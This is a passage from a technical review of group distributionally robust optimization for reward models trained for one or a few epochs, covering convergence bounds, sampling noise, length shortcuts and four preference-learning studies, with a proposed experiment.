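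The bound is loose partly because of the factor m. In the proof, each step uses an example from one randomly chosen group, and the loss on that example must be multiplied by m so that the estimate is right on average. Zhang and colleagues point out that drawing one example from every group at each step removes this factor. With the same constants, the bound would then be 0.28 after 1,250 steps, which is no longer vacuous but is as large as the difference between the two worst groups in the running example (0.90 and 0.62). A bound of 0.05 would still require about 38,000 steps.

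The bound also assumes a convex loss, so it does not apply to a transformer, however long the run. Xie and colleagues found that their 280-million-parameter proxy gave the most weight to one collection of web pages, while their 1-billion-parameter proxy raised the weight of a different collection most. They suggest that the problem may have several local minima, solutions that no small change improves.

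Some theoretical results for group DRO don't require convexity. Cao, Li and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, study a single artificial neuron trained with squared loss when the labels can be wrong in any way. They give an efficient algorithm whose result is within a constant factor of the best solution under the worst group weights. This guarantee allows large errors when the best achievable loss is high, as it is for disputed preferences, and a result for one neuron may not extend to a language model.

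A loose upper bound doesn't show that training will fail. In the early-stopped image experiments, the group DRO networks did far better than this kind of theory could guarantee. Whether group DRO fails in one-epoch reward models has to be tested by experiment.

### Sampling noise in small groups

Under plain shuffling, the smallest group in the running example supplies only 0.64 pairs per batch of 64 on average. Each pair is new to the model, so its loss isn't systematically too low, but one or two losses are too few to estimate the group's average loss accurately. The table shows how long it takes to collect enough pairs for a given difference in average loss between this group and a well-measured one to equal two standard errors. It again assumes that individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.6.

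| Difference in loss | Pairs needed from the smallest group | Steps under plain shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 18 | 29 |
| 0.10 | 144 | 225 |
| 0.05 | 576 | 900 |

A large difference in loss between groups shows up early in the epoch, but a difference of 0.05 takes 72% of the epoch to detect. By then, the average combines losses from many versions of the model. Sampling the groups equally provides losses 25 times as fast, but most of them soon come from repeated pairs.

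The noise also accumulates in the group weights. Suppose the developer divides the summed loss of the group's pairs in each batch by 0.64, so that the result equals the group's average loss in expectation. The chance variation in 800 losses then typically changes the group's final weight relative to the others by about 30% with η_q = 0.01, and by a factor of 14 with η_q = 0.1. A larger step size makes the weights respond faster to real differences, but it amplifies the noise in the exponent by the same factor.

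Heavy weights on a few pairs make the model's updates noisy as well. If individual gradients vary about equally, a batch with weights w_i is as noisy as an ordinary batch of

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

pairs. When all four groups have equal weight under plain shuffling, a batch of 64 is equivalent to about seven ordinary pairs. If the smallest group's weight rises to 90%, the equivalent is less than one pair. At that point group DRO could reduce the model's accuracy in every group, even with correct group weights and no memorization.

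Larger batches don't add information over the whole epoch. A batch of 256 would contain 2.56 pairs from the smallest group on average, but the epoch would have only 312 steps and the same 800 pairs from that group. A compromise is to put exactly two of those pairs in every batch of 64. Each would then come up about three times in the epoch instead of 25.

### Shortcuts that the model learns early

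If a model learns a shortcut before it learns the feature that works in every group, a short run may end while the model still depends on the shortcut. Park and colleagues assume that ERM favors features that are easy to learn but unreliable. The early-stopping results of Sagawa and colleagues fit this assumption. After one epoch of ERM on CelebA, average training accuracy was already 91.3%, but the worst group's was very low.

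High average accuracy and low accuracy on blond men in CelebA are weak evidence about the order in which a network learns features. About 85% of the people in CelebA aren't blond, so a network that answered "not blond" for every photograph would have high average accuracy and get every blond man wrong without having learned anything about gender. Preference pairs don't have this imbalance, because which response comes first is arbitrary and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores.

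Park and colleagues also compare group DRO with progressive data expansion (PDE), which directly addresses the order in which a model learns features. PDE adds training data gradually so that the model can learn the useful features before it trains on the full set. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, and some of its figures come from earlier papers.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | PDE |
|---|---|---|---|
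| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 78.6% | 90.3% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| MetaShift | 82.6% | 85.6% | 78.1% |
| ColorMNIST | 30.9% | 73.1% | 72.9% |

PDE did much better than group DRO on Waterbirds and slightly better on CelebA. On MetaShift, another image dataset, PDE did worse than ERM. On ColorMNIST, where the color of a handwritten digit is the shortcut, it tied with group DRO. The order of training data evidently matters in some cases, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from those of other differences between the methods.

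A small calculation shows why a reward model could learn length before quality. In it, the score is a weighted sum of length and quality, and both weights start at zero. The two responses in each pair differ by 1 in length, and people prefer the longer one in 60% of pairs. The preferred response is always 0.3 higher in quality, so quality predicts every preference, but its differences are smaller than those in length. The table gives the margins when training follows the gradient, with time again equal to the learning rate times the number of steps.

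| Training time | ERM, longer preferred | ERM, shorter preferred | Equal weight for both types, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

Under ERM, the model wrongly ranks every pair in which the shorter response is preferred until a time of about 7.6, so a run that ended before then would have 0% accuracy on that group. Equal group weights prevent this from the start, because the pairs that favor length and the pairs that count against it cancel out.

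Standard group DRO starts with equal group weights. In the running example, the longer response is preferred in two of the four groups and the shorter one in the other two. If length differences are similar in all four groups, the equal weights remove the initial push towards length before any adaptation. Slow adaptation is therefore less of a problem for a shortcut that the groups already balance.

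The protection depends on how the developer defines the groups. If all coding pairs formed a single group, pairs in which the longer response is preferred would have 56% of the initial weight, and about half of the push towards length would remain. Equal weights might not help against a shortcut that the groups don't reflect, such as the style of a particular language model. The weights would respond to it only if it raised the loss in one group more than in others.

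Inexact groups can still be useful. In an experiment with a strong ℓ2 penalty, Sagawa and colleagues grouped the CelebA photographs by whether the person wore lipstick rather than by gender, and added four irrelevant attributes, for a total of 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the exact groups and 37.8% with ERM. But if a reward model were trained with 64 equally sampled groups, each batch of 64 pairs would contain only one pair per group, so covering more possible shortcuts makes the group losses noisier.

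### Whether more epochs would help

More training would help most when the group weights adapt too slowly. With a constant difference of 0.05 between the groups' losses and η_q = 0.01, a second epoch would raise the final ratio of the weights from 1.9 to 3.5. But the second epoch repeats pairs, so its losses predict the loss on new pairs less well. The developer could get a similar ratio in one epoch by collecting another 80,000 pairs or by doubling η_q, which would add noise.

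Extra epochs average out chance variation between batches, since each pair contributes several losses to the group weights, but they add no new examples from the smallest group. Extra epochs would help more against shortcuts that the model learns early. In the calculation above, ERM eventually ranks all pairs correctly, so longer training reduces the benefit of group DRO. With real preference data, a model might instead keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions.

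Unequal label noise is different because more passes can make the problem look smaller without solving it. In the example with two noise levels, 35% of the labels in the disputed group favor the worse answer, compared with 5% in the clean group. As the model memorizes these labels, the disputed group's training loss falls below 0.65 and the group weights become more even, but the model's rankings of new pairs in that group would probably get worse.

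## What experiments on preference data show so far

Experiments on preference data suggest that loss weights still affect a reward model trained for one or two epochs. They provide much less evidence that group DRO helps the worst group. Four studies come close to a test, but none compares ERM with group DRO on the same reward model at different numbers of epochs.

### Fixed weights after one or two epochs

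The most relevant result for reward models is a baseline in *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which studies reward models that adapt to individual users. The baseline multiplies the loss on pairs from minority users by a fixed weight. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model.

Both datasets have simulated users with 20 training pairs each. In Personal-LLM, ten existing reward models score eight responses to every prompt, and each of 100 users combines those scores differently. A user's highest-scoring response counts as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The minority is the 15 users whose preferences the others share least. In DSP, each of 500 users prefers one of five response styles. The majority is the users who prefer the two most common styles (60% and 25% of users), and the minority is those who prefer the other three (5% each).

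Training lasted two epochs on Personal-LLM and one on DSP. The table gives accuracy on test pairs.

| Dataset | Group | Ordinary reward model | With user information | With user information and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | Minority | 56.67% | 70.33% | 73.33% |
| Personal-LLM | Majority | 87.88% | 89.29% | 90.12% |
| DSP | Minority | 31.47% | 69.67% | 72.73% |
| DSP | Majority | 78.76% | 78.40% | 76.38% |

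Minority accuracy in the last column is 16.7 and 41.3 points higher than for the ordinary reward model. Most of that gain comes from giving the model the user's identity, and the weights account for only 3.0 and 3.1 points.

User information matters so much on DSP because its users' preferences conflict. A model that ranked the five styles by popularity would get only 25% of the minority pairs right. The rejected response in each pair has one of the other four styles, chosen at random. Two of those styles are more popular than the user's own, so the model would get those pairs wrong. It would get pairs with the other two styles right half the time on average.

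The gains from the weights are also uncertain. The minority in Personal-LLM has 300 test pairs, so the 3.0-point gain is nine pairs, slightly more than one standard error of a single accuracy. The published DSP accuracies are consistent with a minority test set of 1,500 pairs, where the gain would be 46 pairs, a little under two standard errors if the two models' errors are independent. The 2.0-point fall for the DSP majority is about three standard errors.

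The researchers tried weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Among the weights that improved their fairness measures, they reported the one with the best majority accuracy. Choosing the weight this way makes some apparent improvement likely even if the weights have no effect.

These weights are much milder than those in group DRO. A weight of 1.3 raises the minority's share of the total from 15% to 18.7%, while giving the two groups equal weight would require a weight of 5.7. At large margins, a weight of 1.3 is equivalent to shifting the margin by only 0.26, so if the gains are real, the model was still far from interpolation.

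### Further training on the minority

Another experiment by Zhao, Ni and colleagues gives stronger evidence of this. They took the unweighted model with user information and trained it further on minority pairs alone, which amounts to setting the majority's weight to zero.

| Dataset | Minority, before | Minority, after | Majority, before | Majority, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | 70.33% | 86.67% | 89.29% | 74.47% |
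| DSP | 69.67% | 82.73% | 78.40% | 49.41% |

Accuracy changed by 13 to 29 points. A change this large suggests that the model still had a lot left to fit, as does the second-epoch collapse that Cohere reported.

The model had already trained on these minority pairs, and training on them again greatly improved its results on new pairs from the same users. Repetition therefore doesn't always cause minority overfitting, even with only 300 training pairs. But the simulated preferences follow fixed rules, so they lack the random errors in human labels that a model could memorize. The model also probably saw each minority pair only a few times. If the second stage was as long as the first, it saw each pair four times on Personal-LLM and twice on DSP, compared with 25 times for the smallest group in the running example.

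The large loss for the majority shows how strongly the two groups conflict. Some of this conflict may come from how the researchers built the data, because different users can prefer opposite responses to the same prompt. Groups based on length needn't conflict in this way. A reward model that judged quality well could correctly rank both the pairs where the longer response is preferred and the pairs where the shorter one is, so improving performance on one group might reduce performance on the other much less.

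The proposed method uses soft labels to reduce the conflict. It trains a specialized model for each group, then trains a single model both to minimize the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and to match the relevant specialist's preference probabilities. Minority accuracy reached 75.00% on Personal-LLM and 74.47% on DSP, and majority accuracy reached 91.06% and 78.72%, all higher than with the weights. Weighting may therefore be a poor way to use group labels even when the weights still have an effect.

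### Group DRO without a separate reward model

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the group DRO objective to preference pairs. Its method, GRPO, shares an abbreviation with group relative policy optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.

Their method skips the reward model. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot itself on preference pairs. DPO compares the current model π with the original model π_ref and calculates

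h = log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

The value h is positive if training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(βh), where β is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with margin βh, so group weights should lose their influence at large margins here too.

For their experiment on real data, Ramesh and colleagues used a variant called identity preference optimization (IPO), with the loss

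(h − 1/(2β))²

In these experiments, β is 0.01, so the target for h is 50 on every pair. At the start of training, h is 0 and the loss is 2,500. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss reaches zero at a finite value of h. The weights don't change the target, so they would stop having any effect if the model brought h to 50 on every pair.

The data came from an opinion survey and covered five countries, with 309 preference pairs for China, 376 for India, 570 for Egypt, 572 for Nigeria and 712 for Japan. Each prompt named the country. The preferred response was the most popular answer there, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on 80% of the pairs.

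Ramesh and colleagues report, in plots, that the group-robust version of IPO had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than ordinary IPO, averaged over five runs. The test set holds 10% of the pairs, or about 57 for Egypt and 71 for Japan, so at 70% accuracy the standard error of one model's accuracy on either country is about 5 to 6 points. Ramesh and colleagues also tuned each method separately, and the group-robust version used twice the learning rate, which could explain part of the difference.

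The model did worst on the second and fifth groups, neither of which is the smallest. They are Egypt and Japan if the groups are numbered in the order the researchers list the countries. Japan has the most data of the five. Accuracy on both groups was already low before preference training, so the experiment mainly concerns groups that are hard for the original model, not groups with few examples.

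Training also lasted much longer than one epoch. The training curves extend to about 30,000 iterations, which is at least about 15 passes over the roughly 2,030 training pairs, even if each iteration used a single pair. The learning rate fell only after 4,000 iterations, or nearly two passes, without improvement on validation data. An advantage after so many passes can't show that a single epoch protects group DRO. It suggests that preference training can go on for many epochs without a collapse, though the model probably avoided one because it never fitted the data closely. The worst country's test loss was still well above 1,000, which is consistent with a poor fit, but the training loss could have been much lower.

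### Sampling and differences in difficulty

Ramesh and colleagues' algorithm samples groups in proportion to their size and multiplies each loss by N/N_g, where N is the total number of pairs and N_g is the number in the group. This resembles plain shuffling with loss weights, so each pair, including those in small groups, would come up about once per epoch.

This approach avoids extra repetition but makes updates noisier. In the running example, the factor is 100 for the smallest group. With a step size of 0.01, a single pair with a loss of 0.90 would multiply that group's weight by exp(0.01 × 100 × 0.90), or about 2.5. In the survey data, the factor is at most about 8, so the noise is less severe. The same problem appears in the convergence bounds, where the number of steps needed for a given guarantee grows with the largest factor under proportional sampling and with the number of groups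 under equal sampling. In the running example, these are 100 and 4, so proportional sampling would need 25 times as many steps.

Ramesh and colleagues also ran simulations with 300 preference pairs, two groups and a linear model. They compared ordinary training, fixed weights inversely proportional to group size, and the group-robust method. The group-robust method had a clear advantage when the groups differed in both size and difficulty. When the groups differed only in size, its advantage over fixed weights was smaller, and in one setup the robust version of IPO exactly matched fixed weights. Adjusting the weights during training therefore helps mainly when some groups are harder than others.

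The simulations also show that loss can be a misleading measure of success. In one setup with groups of equal size, the robust version of IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than ordinary IPO but was worse at choosing actions with a high true reward. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

These simulations reveal little about interpolation collapse, although they use linear models like those in the proofs. The two groups have different true reward parameters, so a model with one set of parameters has to compromise between them, and the group weights can keep affecting that compromise however long training lasts.

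### Worst pairs instead of worst groups

A developer can also optimize a worst case without defining any groups. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained reward models against any change in the data up to a chosen size ρ, measured by total variation distance. Here, that distance is the amount of weight that moves from some pairs to others.

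For each batch, their algorithm finds the weights that maximize the average loss within this limit. It moves a share ρ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. With 64 pairs in a batch and ρ = 0.2, 12 pairs lose all their weight, another loses most of it, and the worst pair's share rises from 1.6% to 21.6%. With ρ = 1, the model trains only on the worst pair in each batch.

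Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B reward models on 400,000 preference pairs for two epochs. The table gives the models' accuracy on the four categories of RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| ρ | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
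| 0.4 | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| 1.0 | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

At the setting with the best average accuracy, training on the worst pairs beat ordinary training by only 0.6 points, about one standard error of the difference. The same setting lowered accuracy on Chat-Hard, the worst category, by 2.5 points, more than three standard errors.

The gain in reasoning is uncertain. Over five runs with ρ = 0.4, reasoning accuracy averaged only 52.1%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. A single run at that setting had accuracy above 70% on all seven subsets, and on one subset of the reasoning questions it was 23.4 points more accurate than ordinary training, but the five-run average shows that this run isn't representative.

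Label noise could explain why large values of ρ do so much harm. If 84% of labels matched the majority view, a batch of 64 would contain about 10 contrary labels, and the pair with the highest loss would often be one of them. Concentrating the weight on that pair would train the model on the wrong ranking. Group DRO is less sensitive to individual mislabeled pairs because it averages the losses within a group, although it still gives more weight to groups with noisier labels.

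However, label noise can't be the whole explanation. When Mandal and colleagues applied the same weighting to DPO on the same data, accuracy on test pairs from that dataset rose from 60.9% at ρ = 0 to 64.5% at ρ = 1, but accuracy on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness fell from 69.2% to 64.5%. The effect of extreme weights evidently depends on the training method as well as the data.

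Weighting the pairs had a strong effect in reward model training over two epochs, but this is limited evidence about group DRO because the tested method sets its weights differently. Its weights depend only on the order of the losses in a batch, so it keeps shifting weight to the worst pair even when all the losses are tiny, whereas group DRO almost stops adjusting its weights. The theorem of Zhai and colleagues also doesn't cover the tested method, because the method gives many pairs zero weight.

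### Constraints on differences between groups

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) minimizes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss but limits how much the model's results can differ between demographic groups. One version requires the average probability that the model gives to the recorded preference to be similar across groups. A second compares groups separately for correct and incorrect rankings, and a third compares them among people who share another attribute, such as age.

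Training adds a penalty for each violation and raises the penalty while the violation continues. Group DRO similarly raises the weight of a group with a high loss, but the constraint can be satisfied without helping the worse group. If two groups average 0.80 and 0.60, lowering the first to 0.60 would satisfy the constraint but wouldn't improve group DRO's objective. The Bradley–Terry loss discourages such a solution but doesn't rule it out.

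These constraints would also stop working at interpolation. If a reward model gives every recorded preference in its training data a probability close to 1, every group's average is close to 1 and the constraints are satisfied. The model could still do much worse on new pairs from one group. The paper's theory accounts for this with an error term that shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, much like Sagawa and colleagues' size adjustment.

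A true single pass would avoid this problem, because the averages would come from new pairs. But the published algorithm trains the reward model until its loss nearly stops changing, then adjusts the penalties and repeats. To train for one epoch, a developer would have to update the model and the penalties together.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a preference dataset with demographic information, starting from three small language models. They used the reward models to choose answers on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. For questions without enough information to identify the right answer, the Gemma model's bias score fell from 14.73 to between 6.81 and 12.96, depending on the constraint. The other two models' scores also fell.

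The comparison is with the original language models rather than ordinary reward models trained on the same preference data, so some or all of the improvement could come from the preference data. A lower bias score also doesn't show that the reward model ranks more pairs correctly in its worst group.

### The missing comparison

The four studies differ in what they trained, how long they trained it and what they compared.

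| Study | Model trained | Passes over the data | Compared with | Main result for disadvantaged groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Ni and colleagues | Reward model | 1 or 2 | Same model without weights | Minority accuracy about 3 points higher |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Chatbot | At least 15 | Ordinary IPO | Higher worst-country accuracy |
| Mandal and colleagues | Reward model | 2 | Ordinary reward model | Worst category 2.5 points lower at ρ = 0.2 |
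| Choi and colleagues | Reward model | Until the loss levels off | Original language model | Lower bias scores |

Only Ramesh and colleagues used the group DRO objective, and they didn't train a reward model or stop after one epoch. In the table, only the DSP result comes from a reward model trained with group weights for a single epoch, but those weights were fixed and small. A gain from weighting shows that the weights still had an effect, but the short training may not be the reason, because the same weights might have helped just as much after five epochs. Malik and colleagues varied the number of epochs for reward models, but not the group objective.

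A direct test would train the same reward model with ERM, fixed equal group weights and group DRO, in separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. Every run would need its own learning rate schedule. This adds up to 45 epochs of training, or 135 with three random seeds. Researchers would then measure each finished model's loss on the training pairs and its accuracy on new pairs, separately for each group.

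If interpolation collapse is the problem, group DRO's advantage over ERM should shrink as the training loss approaches zero in every group. If the advantage disappears while the larger groups still have high losses, minority overfitting is a more likely cause. Repeating the experiment with plain shuffling would then show whether equal sampling is responsible. If group DRO has no advantage even after one epoch, the cause is probably something else, such as label noise or slow adaptation.

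Detecting a 3-point change in group DRO's advantage between one epoch and eight would require a large test set. The change is calculated from four accuracies, each with its own sampling error. If all four are near 50% and their errors are independent, the smallest group needs about 4,400 test pairs for a 3-point change to equal two standard errors. Testing all the models on the same pairs would probably reduce this number, because the models would make many of the same mistakes.

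A group with only 800 pairs can't supply that many test pairs, but researchers could shrink a larger group. In the running example, they could keep 800 of the 31,200 chat pairs with shorter preferred responses for training and set aside 4,400 of the rest for testing. The group would then be small in training, but the researchers could still measure the model's accuracy on it precisely.
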